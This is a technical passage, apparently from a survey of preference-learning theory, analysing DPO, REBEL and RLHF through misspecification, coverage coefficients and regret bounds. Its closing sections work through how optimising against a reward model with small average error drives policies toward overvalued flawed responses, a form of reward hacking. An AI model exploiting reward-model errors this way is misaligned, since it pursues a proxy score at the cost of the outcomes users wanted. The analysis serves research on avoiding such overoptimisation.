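where R is the largest possible reward, |Π| the number of policies in the class, N the number of comparisons and 1 − δ the confidence level. Raising R from 1 to 2 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 218. With accurate ratings, their methods avoid this exponential factor. They assume only that the ratings' average squared error on reward differences is small.

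### Realisability and the two sources of average error

A target is realisable if some member of the class represents it exactly. For a policy class, the target is the optimal policy π_r for the given reward r. Viano and colleagues assume realisability for every bounded reward function, and they note that the derivation of DPO already depends on it.

When the target is not realisable, some error remains even with unlimited data. The approximation error is the average error of the best policy in the class. The estimation error is the additional error from training on a finite sample. For least squares in a linear class, the two add up exactly to the average error ε. A larger class can lower the approximation error, but it usually needs more data to keep the estimation error down, as the factor ln|Π| in the DPO guarantee indicates.

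Gao and colleagues consider REBEL's assumption of a small regression error plausible because the regression can use the log-ratio of any policy in the class, and transformers form a very flexible class. If these log-ratios can match the reward differences, the average error goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

Log-linear policies make the argument precise. Let π(y|x) be proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)) for a feature vector φ with d entries. The normalising constants cancel, so the difference between the log-ratios of two responses is

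(θ − θ_old) · ( φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) ).

REBEL's fitting step is then ordinary linear regression. If the reward is linear in the same features, the approximation error is zero and only the estimation error remains, with the d/n rate given earlier. If the reward is not linear in the features, more data cannot reduce ε below the approximation error. Gao and colleagues extend the example to very wide neural networks, with an effective dimension in place of d.

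They also report the regression loss from training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on summaries. The loss fell during training and stayed "relatively low", given that most rewards lay between −10 and 10. This is modest evidence for the assumption. The range covers rewards across many prompts, while the regression only has to predict differences between two summaries of the same post, which are probably much smaller. Both summaries also come from the current policy, so if its summaries become more alike, their scores move closer together and the loss can fall even if the regression explains no larger share of the differences. A better comparison would be the loss of an unchanged policy, which equals the mean squared difference between the two scores.

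The measured loss also covers only responses sampled from the current policy, so the pointwise errors that Gao and colleagues expect could still occur.

### Three responses and one feature

A small example shows the effects of the policy class separately from those of the data. A prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with rewards 0, 1 and 0. The policy class is log-linear with a single feature, which is 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. The feature could be length, if the medium-length response is the best one. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third, the implicit rewards are 0, w and 2w, up to a common constant, where the slope w is the only parameter that training can adjust.

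Suppose 98% of the training pairs consist of a and b, 1% of b and c, and 1% of a and c. Least squares minimises

0.98 · (w − 1)² + 0.01 · (w + 1)² + 0.01 · (2w)².

The minimum is at w = 0.97/1.03, or about 0.94.

| Pair | True difference | Fitted difference | Share of pairs | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b minus a | 1 | 0.94 | 98% | 0.003 |
| c minus b | −1 | 0.94 | 1% | 0.038 |
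| c minus a | 0 | 1.88 | 1% | 0.035 |

The fitted policy ranks c first, even though the average squared error is about 0.08 and the fit is nearly perfect on 98% of pairs. It gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65, so its expected true reward is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for the reference policy. DPO's logistic loss, with unlimited comparisons in the same proportions, also gives a slope of 0.94.

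No set of weights can make this class rank b first, because b always lies between a and c. The best the class can do is keep w = 0, which leaves the policy at the reference. Least squares gives this slope if the three pairs are equally common. The average error is then 0.67, more than eight times as large as before, even though the policy is better. The two averages are over different pair distributions, so comparing them does not show which policy to prefer.

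A more expressive class removes this problem. A lookup table stores a separate value for each response, so with enough data on all three pairs it can fit the rewards exactly. If the data contain only a and b, the table still fits their difference exactly, but its average error is zero whether it gives c a value of −100 or 100. In practice the optimiser determines c's value. If gradient descent adjusts the table's values directly, starting from the reference policy, it raises b's value by 0.5, lowers a's by 0.5 and leaves c's at 0. The policy then treats c as 0.5 better than a, although no data support this. The one-feature class also fits the a–b pairs perfectly, with w = 1, and gives c twice the score of b.

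The estimate of c's reward improves only gradually as observations of c are added. Among 1,000 comparisons in the original proportions, about 20 involve c. For the lookup table, the standard error is about 0.07 for the reward difference between a and b, and about 0.47 for c's reward relative to the other two. A more expressive class can remove the approximation error, but it doesn't make up for having so few comparisons that involve c.

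### DPO as a misspecified estimator

Real policy classes are much larger than the one-feature class but still restricted. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a network with a trillion parameters cannot set their probabilities independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what DPO does when the true reward lies outside the set of implicit rewards the class can express.

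With unlimited data, DPO provably selects the implicit reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. If the policy class contains the right policy, the weights do not matter as long as the data determine the reward. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect.

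In their example, three responses have rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, starting from θ = 0, and β = 1. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits their reward difference by setting θ close to 1. This raises the probability of the first response and lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward, so the expected reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. If nearly all comparisons are instead between the first and second responses, θ is about −0.5 and the expected reward rises to about 1.20.

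The failure occurs even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. Poor coverage by the starting policy is a separate cause of failure in DPO, but it is not the cause here because the starting policy gives each response one third of the probability. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the expected reward in this example, because it searches for the highest-value policy in the class, which always includes the starting policy.

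Their proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. Without a restriction, these numbers could explain all the comparisons and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises values of δ for which

E[ δ(x, y) · ∇ ln π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π_ref(·|x),

averaged over prompts, differs from zero, where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This expression measures how much a reward of δ would push the policy away from the reference in a small RLHF step. The restriction lets δ absorb only those parts of the reward that the policy class cannot act on.

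In the one-feature example, the gradient is −1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, so δ must be equal for a and c. The true reward 0, 1, 0 satisfies this condition, so AuxDPO can assign the whole reward to δ and keep w = 0, the best slope for this class. It finds this solution whenever at least two of the three pairs occur in the data. With only a–b pairs, many combinations of w and δ fit equally well, so AuxDPO cannot make up for the missing comparisons.

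Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When it was trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO on held-out questions. In their other tests, which checked whether a model gave the preferred answer a higher score, AuxDPO beat DPO for all three models, though a rival method did slightly better than AuxDPO in one case.

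These gains do not establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores. The extra numbers can also account for mislabelled comparisons, which would help even if the class contained the right policy. The theory also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near its reference, but the values used in practice can be small. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained their DPO baseline with β = 0.05.

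Choosing different pairs can also reduce the problem. If both responses are sampled independently from the reference policy, the least-squares fit agrees with the RLHF solution for small updates. Gopalan and colleagues show that this solution is a natural policy gradient step, a gradient step rescaled by how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. Gao and colleagues derive the same kind of step from a linearised round of REBEL. The agreement between the fit and the RLHF solution explains why equal pair weights gave the best slope in the one-feature example, where the reference policy was uniform. This agreement holds only to first order, so it can fail when the policy moves far in one round.

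### When a separate reward model helps

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare two-stage RLHF with DPO when either the reward model or the policy may be too restricted. They measure a policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and first assume unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Reward class contains r* | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
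|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| yes | no | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and strictly better in some problems |
| no | yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and strictly better in some problems |
| no | no | either can win; they tie if both classes express the same reward differences |

If only the policy class is restricted, RLHF can first learn the correct reward and then look for the best policy in that class. DPO fits a policy to the reward differences directly, and the closest fit may have a lower value than the best policy available. If only the reward model is restricted, RLHF optimises a distorted reward, while DPO avoids the distortion by fitting the policy to the comparisons.

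Online DPO draws new pairs as the policy changes, but this does not always close the gap with RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with a restricted policy class in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO and worse than RLHF. When the policy and reward classes are both restricted and equally expressive, however, online DPO can outperform both other methods.

For models of the same size, they argue that the policy usually has the harder target. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it must also learn how promising each opening is. Suppose a response earns 1 if it ends correctly and 0 otherwise. After one opening, the reference policy ends correctly 90% of the time, and after another 10%. For β = 0.5, the values the policy needs for the two openings are

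0.5 · ln(0.9 · e² + 0.1) ≈ 0.95 and 0.5 · ln(0.1 · e² + 0.9) ≈ 0.25.

These values depend on the reference policy as well as the reward, so a simple rule for judging finished responses can require complicated token probabilities. But developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention a case with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, where the reward model might be the weaker of the two.

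The difference in difficulty can also affect estimation error. Shi and colleagues study two-token responses with d features, only k of which affect the first token's reward. A reward model that searches for the few relevant features can achieve an average error of order k · ln d / n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d², because the token values involve many features even when the reward involves few. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k · ln d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d.

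That advantage relies on an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which can take too long to compute in large problems. The efficient alternative has a guaranteed error of order √(k · ln d / n). At n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, this is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for d/n. The theorem therefore does not show that the efficient estimator beats DPO in the range where the lower bound for DPO applies. Standard reward-model training uses neither estimator.

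Their experiments use GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with another GPT-2 Large model supplying the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was restricted and the reward was exact, but online DPO won when the reward model was restricted and the policy was fully trained. When both were restricted, RLHF did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a particularly weak reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned preferences from fewer samples than DPO's implicit reward. The direction of this result agrees with the sparse-feature theorem, but the test does not show that sparsity was the reason.

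### Preferences that no reward can represent

All the results for RLHF and DPO so far assume that some true reward generates the preferences. Wills and colleagues ask what happens to DPO when none does. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y′, which is ln( P / (1 − P) ) for a preference probability P. Under the Bradley–Terry model, f(y, y′) is the reward of y minus that of y′. Adding the differences around three responses gives

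f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0,

because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Wills and colleagues prove that a reward function exists if and only if this sum is zero for every triangle of responses, apart from sets of triangles with zero probability.

Circular preferences violate the condition, but so can preferences with a clear order. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a probability of 73%. The log-odds of each preference are 1, so the sum around the triangle is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the rewards differed by 1 at each step, annotators would prefer A to C 88% of the time.

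Careless annotation can make pooled choices inconsistent with every Bradley–Terry reward function, even when the attentive annotators share one. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, but one annotator in five chooses at random. The preference for A over B and for B over C falls to 68.5%, and the preference for A over C falls to 80.5%. The log-odds are 0.78, 0.78 and 1.42. If the pooled choices followed a reward function, the first two would sum to the third, but they exceed it by 0.14.

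Wills and colleagues measure the violation by the mean square of this sum over random triangles, which they call the triangle-curl, I. The best possible fit with scores leaves a mean squared error in log-odds of I/3. The smallest possible excess log loss is at most I/24 if the score class is unrestricted, and at least δ²I/6 if all true and predicted preference probabilities lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. In the 73% example, with A, B and C equally likely and each drawn independently, I is 2/9. For δ = 0.2, the smallest possible excess loss is therefore between 0.0015 and 0.0093 nats, and a larger network cannot remove it.

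Their bound for a trained model is the sum of approximation error, the triangle-curl term and estimation error. The approximation term shrinks as the network grows, but very slowly if the input has many dimensions. For an input with 100 dimensions and the smoothest rewards their theorem covers, doubling the width reduces this term by less than 3%. A larger network can also increase the estimation term.

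When the triangle condition fails, the best least-squares score for a response is its average log-odds against responses drawn from the training distribution. In the 73% example, the scores of A, B and C are 0.67, 0 and −0.67. If the training data instead contain only A and B, in equal proportions, the difference between their scores rises from 0.67 to 1, although annotators' preferences between them have not changed. So there is no r* independent of the training distribution against which to measure pointwise error.

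## What regret bound follows from average error

If a true reward exists, a small average error under μ limits the regret of an optimised policy, provided the policy's responses are not too rare under μ. The coverage coefficient C measures how rare they are.

### Changing the distribution

Write d(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) − c(x) for the signed error, so that ε is the mean of d² under μ. Suppose a policy π answers prompts from the same source. Its expected squared error weights each response by π(y|x) instead of μ(y|x). Multiplying and dividing by μ(y|x) gives

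E_π[ d² ] = E_μ[ (π(y|x) / μ(y|x)) · d² ] ≤ C · ε, where C is the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x).

If π ever gives a response that μ never produces, C is infinite and there is no bound.

In the example where the reward model is wrong on 0.1% of responses, ε is 0.001. A policy that gives those flawed responses 1% of the time and otherwise answers like μ has C = 10. Its expected squared error is 0.01, which equals C · ε because all of the error lies where the ratio is largest. The other reward model in that example scores every response 0.032 too high or too low, so its expected squared error stays at 0.001 under any policy. C · ε is thus the worst case across the ways the errors could be distributed.

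Regret depends on expected rewards, so what matters is the mean of d under π. Its absolute value is at most √(C · ε), but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a better bound:

| E_π[ d ] | = | E_μ[ (π/μ) · d ] | ≤ √( E_μ[ (π/μ)² ] ) · √ε = √( C_avg · ε ).

Here C_avg = E_π[ π/μ ] is the ratio averaged over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 + χ², where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the mean of (π/μ − 1)² under μ. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so C_avg ≤ C. For the policy with 1% flawed responses, C_avg is 1.08, and the bound on the mean error falls from 0.1 to 0.033, compared with an actual mean error of 0.01.

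The optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective shows how the two coefficients grow. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) measures the coverage of such policies using the same chi-squared divergence.

 In the 0.1% example, with μ as the reference policy, the coefficients are as follows.

| β | Share of flawed responses | Largest ratio C | Average ratio C_avg | Mean error under the policy | Bound √(C_avg · ε) |
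|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 129 | 17.5 | 0.129 | 0.132 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 957 | 915 | 0.957 | 0.957 |

The bound is about ten times too high at β = 0.5 but almost exact at the two smaller values, because there the policy has moved towards the responses on which the reward model is wrong.

### How far selection can shift a policy

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from μ and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The returned response can belong to a set S only if at least one of the n draws does, which has probability at most n·μ(S). This is true for every S, so C ≤ n. The bound holds for any selection rule, even if the reward model always gives the worst response the highest reward.

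With n = 100, the flawed set's share in the example rises from 0.1% to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, just below the limit of 10%. The bound on the mean error, √(n · ε), is 0.1 for n = 10. It reaches 1 for n = 1,000, where it rules out no error on a scale from 0 to 1.

One can also cap the ratio of a policy's response probabilities to the reference policy's at M. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that, under this cap, the policy with the highest win rate under the learned reward r̂ draws only from the top 1/M of reference responses, ranked by r̂. In the example, flawed responses make up 10% of this policy's output when M = 100 and all of it when M = 1,000.

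A KL penalty gives a similar limit if the learned reward r̂ lies between 0 and 1 for every response. The exact optimum then has a ratio of at most e^(1/β), which is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. The condition applies to every response but restricts only the size of r̂.

### When the prompts change as well

The prompts annotators see may differ from those users send, so Tang and colleagues apply the chi-squared argument to prompts and responses together. A policy's KL penalty is the same under r̂ and r*, so it cancels when the policy's two values are compared. Those values differ by at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the training distribution.

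They then bound √(1 + χ²) by the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the annotated prompts but 10% of users' prompts, and the distributions otherwise agree. The prompt factor is

√( 0.1²/0.01 + 0.9²/0.99 ) ≈ 1.35.

If C_avg is 10 on every prompt, the policy factor is √10, or about 3.16. With ε = 0.001, the bound on the difference in value is 1.35 · 3.16 · 0.032, or about 0.135. It would be 0.1 if the prompts had not changed. The policy factor is the square root of the largest C_avg on any prompt, so a single rare prompt with C_avg = 10,000 would raise it to 100.

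Evaluating the policy on more prompts reduces the sampling error in the bound but not this term. Developers can lower this term by improving the fit or by collecting comparisons on responses closer to the policy's.

The theorem concerns the value of a single policy, so its ε includes any error in the constant for each prompt. That error cancels in regret, which is the difference between two policies' values.

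### When the form of the error is known

Density ratios allow the error to take any form. If the reward model can only be wrong in certain ways, data on some responses also limit the error on others. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a coefficient based on this idea. It is the smallest number C_class such that, for every reward function in the class,

(mean squared error under the target policy) ≤ C_class · (mean squared error under μ).

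Suppose the reward is a weight times a single feature. The feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability under μ, while the target policy only produces responses where the feature is 2. The largest density ratio is infinite because μ never produces such responses. But if the weight is off by 0.03, the squared error is 0.0009 under μ and 0.0036 under the target policy, so C_class is 4.

This requires the true reward to belong to the class. If annotators dislike responses with a feature value of 2 for a reason the feature does not capture, the error on those responses can be arbitrarily large even though C_class is still 4.

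### Whether a better bound is possible

Without such restrictions, no algorithm can improve much on √(C · ε). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study algorithms that may sample from the reference policy, look up its probabilities and query r̂, but never see r*. They measure coverage by C_avg for the comparison policy. For any such algorithm and any attainable coverage level C* of at least 16, they prove that there is a problem with regret of at least

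¼ · √( C* · ε ).

A small example shows why. Suppose two separate sets of responses, S₁ and S₂, each have probability 1% under μ, and r̂ is 0.5 for every response. The true reward could be 0.724 on S₁ and 0.276 on S₂, or the reverse. All other scores are correct, so ε is 0.02 · 0.224², or about 0.001, in both cases.

The algorithm receives the same scores in both worlds, so it must choose the same policy. A comparison policy that always answers from the better set has a coverage coefficient of 100 and a value of 0.724. Any policy the algorithm chooses has an average value of at most 0.5 over the two worlds, so its regret is at least 0.224 in one of them. More computation doesn't help, because the algorithm lacks information about r*.

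The error on a single response is a special case of the same bound. A policy that always gives response y on prompt x has a coverage coefficient of 1/μ(y|x) on that prompt, which gives the earlier bound for responses with a minimum probability. If a single C bounded the coefficient for every policy, each response would need a probability of at least 1/C, and the average guarantee would become pointwise.

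Song and colleagues call this condition global coverage and prove that DPO cannot be guaranteed to approach the optimal policy without it. For RLHF, which samples from the policy during training, it is enough to cover the policies within a given KL distance of the reference, although limiting that distance does not by itself keep the coefficient small. The difference arises because DPO's loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so the policy can shift probability to other responses without increasing the loss. RLHF penalizes such shifts because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples.

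### REBEL with an exact fit

A regret bound must also account for how the algorithm turns scores into a policy. Gao and colleagues do this for REBEL, which regresses reward differences onto changes in the policy's log-probabilities. Their theorem takes the reward r as given, so in this and the next three subsections, ε is the regression error relative to r, and regret is the loss in expected r.

Write f_t(x, y) = (1/η) · ln( π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) for the predictor fitted in round t. If its differences match those of r for every pair of responses, the new policy is proportional to π_t · exp( η · r ), as noted earlier. This is mirror descent, a standard method for optimising over probability distributions by multiplying and renormalising. After T rounds, π_T maximises E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π₀)/(ηT), by the derivation of the optimal policy given earlier. No comparison policy π_c can do better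 on that objective, and so

E_{π_c}[ r ] − E_{π_T}[ r ] ≤ KL(π_c ‖ π₀) / (ηT).

If η = 1 and the comparison policy is 5 nats from the starting policy, the regret is at most 0.1 after 50 rounds. The bound has no coverage coefficient because there is no error for a change of distribution to amplify.

### REBEL with a small average error

The theorem itself replaces the exact fit with an average condition. Of the two responses in each pair, y comes from the current policy π_t and y′ from a base distribution, which can be a fixed dataset or π_t itself. In this argument μ stands for the base distribution. The assumption is that, in every round,

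E[ ( f_t(x, y) − f_t(x, y′) − ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) )² ] ≤ ε.

**Splitting the error.** Let Δ(x, y) = f_t(x, y) − r(x, y). For a given prompt, let Δ_π be its mean over responses from π_t and Δ_μ its mean over responses from μ. The two responses are independent given the prompt, so the cross terms vanish and the expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

- the variance of Δ over the current policy's responses,
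- the variance of Δ over the base distribution's responses,
- the squared gap (Δ_π − Δ_μ)².

Each part is averaged over prompts and cannot be negative, so each is at most ε. Suppose the errors are 0.03 and 0.01 on two equally likely responses from the current policy, and 0.04 and −0.04 on two equally likely responses from the base distribution. The parts are then 0.0001, 0.0016 and 0.0004, and their sum, 0.0021, is the mean squared error over the four possible pairs.

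**Mirror descent on a slightly wrong reward.** By the definition of f_t, the new policy is always proportional to π_t · exp( η(r + Δ) ). Subtracting a constant for each prompt does not change it. REBEL therefore performs exact mirror descent on the learned advantage

A_t(x, y) = r(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − E_{π_t}[ r + Δ ],

which is the amount by which a response's fitted reward exceeds the current policy's average.

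Now follow the KL divergence from the comparison policy to the current one. In each round it falls by η · E_{π_c}[A_t] − ln Z_t, where Z_t is the normalising constant. Suppose |A_t| never exceeds A and η ≤ 1/A. Since e^z ≤ 1 + z + z² for z ≤ 1, and A_t averages zero under π_t, ln Z_t is at most η²A². The divergence cannot fall below zero, and from a uniform start over the set Y of possible responses it is at most ln|Y|. Adding up the rounds gives

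Σ E_{π_c}[ A_t ] ≤ ln|Y| / η + T · η · A².

The step size η = √( ln|Y| / (A²T) ) makes the two terms equal, and the right-hand side becomes 2A√( T · ln|Y| ).

**Changing the distribution.** The regret in round t is the mean under π_c of the real advantage, r − E_{π_t}[r]. It differs from the mean of A_t because of the fitting error. With C as the largest ratio π_c/μ, the mean squared difference between the two advantages under π_c is at most C times that under μ. Gao and colleagues bound the latter by 2ε for the error on the base distribution's responses plus 8ε for the error on the current policy's responses. This gives

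average regret over T rounds ≤ 2A√( ln|Y| / T ) + √( 10 · C · ε ).

At least one of the T policies must do as well as the average, but it need not be the last one.

The factor of 10 is larger than necessary. The difference between the two advantages is Δ_π − Δ(x, y), and its mean square under μ is the variance of Δ under μ plus the squared gap. These are two of the three parts above, so they add up to at most ε. The second term can therefore be √(C · ε).

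### How large the bound is

With ε = 0.001, the second term is 0.32 for C = 10 and 3.2 for C = 1,000. Regret cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie in [0, 1], so the larger value is vacuous. Removing the factor of 10 lowers the two values to 0.1 and 1, which still leaves the bound for C = 1,000 vacuous. More rounds do not reduce the second term, since only the first term depends on T.

The first term is also large for text. Gao and colleagues limited summaries to 53 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln|Y| is about 573, so for A = 1 reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 229,000 rounds. One pass over their 117,000 training prompts in batches of 512 gives only about 229. A trained starting policy needs fewer rounds, because the proof uses ln|Y| only as an upper bound on the divergence from π_c to π₀. If that divergence is 30 nats, 12,000 rounds are enough. The theorem is more useful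 for showing how regret scales with ε and C than for guaranteeing low regret in a particular training run.

The proof also assumes that the learned advantages stay within A for every prompt, response and round. This pointwise condition limits their size, not their accuracy, and a small average error does not imply it. If f_t is 1,000 too high on a response with a probability of 10⁻¹² under both π_t and μ, the mean squared error on pairs rises by only about 2 · 10⁻⁶, but A rises to about 1,000, which increases the first term.

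The argument also allows large negative advantages, as long as their mean square under π_t is small, because the inequality for e^z holds for all z ≤ 1. Very large positive advantages remain a problem wherever they occur, because the next update multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of η times its advantage.

### Why one response must come from the current policy

Regret compares π_c with π_t, so the proof requires the average fitting error on responses from both. The coverage coefficient transfers the error from μ to π_c. The π_t term requires no coefficient because one response in each pair comes from π_t.

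If both responses came from a fixed μ, the regression might never include a response the current policy has started to produce. In the earlier example with three responses and data on only a and b, a lookup table could assign c a value of 100 without any regression error, and mirror descent would make c increasingly likely. When one response comes from π_t, c enters the training pairs once the policy produces it with any frequency, and the next regression fits the reward supplied for c.

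Gao and colleagues note that another distribution ν_t can replace π_t in the pairs, but the bound then gains a further factor, the largest ratio π_t/ν_t. Uniform sampling over all responses could make this factor as large as the number of responses. In one experiment they used the worst of five samples from π_t for ν_t and the best of five for μ, which they found helpful because it widens the reward gap within each pair. This choice makes the extra factor at least 10,000, because the worst of five samples lies in the top-scoring tenth of responses only if all five do, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵ rather than 0.1. Taking the best of five for μ can lower C by at most a factor of five compared with sampling directly from π_t.

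The theorem also has a version for preferences that no reward function can represent. Its goal is a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats on average. The proof compares the learned policy with every possible opponent, so μ must cover all policies, which makes the coefficient C at least |Y|, the number of possible replies. With 1,000 stock replies, √(10 · C · ε) stays below 1 only if ε is below 0.0001, and open-ended text has so many possible replies that this condition cannot realistically be met.

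### From the supplied reward to the true reward

In RLHF the supplied reward is usually learned. Sahu and Wells (2026) point out in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that REBEL's reward is not the one annotators use and "can be considered noisy". But its errors do not average out over repeated queries as random noise would, because a fixed reward model gives the same response the same score every time.

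Let π̂ be the policy obtained and π_c the comparison policy. Adding and subtracting their expected learned rewards splits the true regret into three terms:

E_{π_c}[ r* ] − E_{π̂}[ r* ] = E_{π_c}[ r* − r̂ ] + ( E_{π_c}[ r̂ ] − E_{π̂}[ r̂ ] ) + E_{π̂}[ r̂ − r* ].

The first term is the amount by which r̂ undervalues the comparison policy. The second is regret measured under the learned reward, which REBEL's theorem bounds. The third is the amount by which r̂ overvalues the policy obtained. Any constant c(x) cancels between the first and third terms.

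Now let μ_RM be the distribution of the annotated responses and ε_RM the reward model's average error under it. The chi-squared bound gives

true regret ≤ √( C_c · ε_RM ) + regret in r̂ + √( C_π̂ · ε_RM ),

where C_c and C_π̂ are the average coverage coefficients of π_c and π̂ relative to μ_RM. Let ε_RM be 0.001 and the regret in r̂ be 0.1. If both coefficients are 10, the bound is 0.3. If C_π̂ is 1,000, the bound is 1.2 and excludes nothing.

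The 0.1% example shows that the third term can dominate. Suppose the comparison policy is μ_RM itself and π̂ gives only flawed responses. The three terms are then −0.001, −0.4995 and 1, so the true regret is 0.4995, even though optimisation raised the expected learned reward from 0.5005 to 1.

REBEL's theorem requires coverage only of the comparison policy, because its regression data are updated to follow the current policy each round. The annotated data are not updated this way, so they must cover both the final policy and the comparison policy. Developers cannot check coverage of the final policy when they collect the data, because that policy depends on r̂ and its errors. Pessimistic methods, which lower the scores of poorly covered responses, can avoid the need to cover the final policy.

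By Jensen's inequality, C_avg is at least e^KL, so a measured KL divergence gives a lower limit on the coefficient. The REBEL-trained summarisation model described earlier ended 29.0 nats from its starting policy. If the annotated summaries had come from that starting policy, C_π̂ would be at least e²⁹, or about 4 · 10¹². On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the third term would then be below 1 only if ε_RM were below about 2.5 · 10⁻¹³. But this model's summaries won most comparisons with human-written ones, so the reward model's errors can't have been arranged in the worst way the bound allows.

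## How optimisation can turn a small average error into a large loss

Optimisation raises the probability of responses with high learned rewards, including those the reward model overvalues. These overvalued responses can make up most of the optimised policy's output even if they are too rare under the training distribution μ to affect the average error much.

### Optimising the 0.1% example

In the running example, the reward model scores the flawed 0.1% of responses at 1 instead of 0 and correctly scores all others at 0.5. Its average squared error is therefore 0.001. Best-of-n sampling returns a flawed response with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With μ as the reference policy, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^(0.5/β).

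| Optimisation | Share of flawed responses | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward | KL divergence from μ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 3.7 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.1 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| β = 0.05 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 6.4 |

Making the flaw rarer helps best-of-n much more than it helps the penalised optimum. If flawed responses become a thousand times rarer, the average error also falls by a factor of 1,000. With best-of-n, the same change raises the n at which flawed responses make up half of the output from about 693 to about 693,000. Under the KL penalty, it only lowers the β at which they make up half of the output from 0.072 to 0.036.

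The ordinary responses in this example are all equally good, so optimisation has nothing to gain. When some responses are better than others, a reward model can improve a policy under moderate optimisation and still ruin it under stronger optimisation. Suppose that 10% of responses are excellent, with true and learned rewards of 0.8. At β = 0.1, excellent responses make up 66% of outputs and flawed ones 5%, so the expected true reward rises from 0.53 to 0.67. At β = 0.05, the flawed share is 35% and the true reward drops to 0.52, and at β = 0.025 it is only 0.03. Over the same steps, the learned reward rises from 0.53 to 0.72, 0.87 and then 0.99.

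### When a data distribution is safe

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, call the combination of a small training error and a large regret an *error-regret mismatch*. They ask which data distributions rule it out. Their measure of error is the mean absolute error as a fraction of the range of true rewards:

ε_abs = E[ | r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) | ] / ( max r* − min r* ), with (x, y) drawn from μ.

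Regret is also rescaled, so that the best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. A distribution is safe for an error level ε_abs and a regret limit L if every policy that is optimal for a reward function with an error of at most ε_abs has a regret below L. One such policy with a regret of L or more makes the distribution unsafe. In the 0.1% example, the true rewards span 0.5, so ε_abs is 0.002. Without a penalty, the optimal policy for r̂ gives only flawed responses and has a regret of 1, so μ is unsafe at this error level for every L.

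Their first result is positive. If μ gives every prompt–response pair a positive probability, it is safe once the error is small enough. A sufficient condition is

ε_abs < k · p_min · L / √2,

where p_min is the smallest probability of any pair. The factor k compares the range of policy values with the range of rewards; it is at most 1, and exactly 1 when there is a single prompt. Like the earlier bound for responses with a minimum probability, the condition works by forcing accuracy on the rarest response. For one prompt with ten stock replies, each with a probability of at least 5%, an error below 0.0035 keeps regret under 10%. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, the error would have to be below 6 · 10⁻³². Fluri and colleagues prove that no better analysis could relax the condition by more than a factor of √2.

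When optimisation penalises leaving the reference policy, their positive result is weaker. A small enough error then ensures only that the optimised policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy was not already optimal for the penalised true objective.

### When it is unsafe

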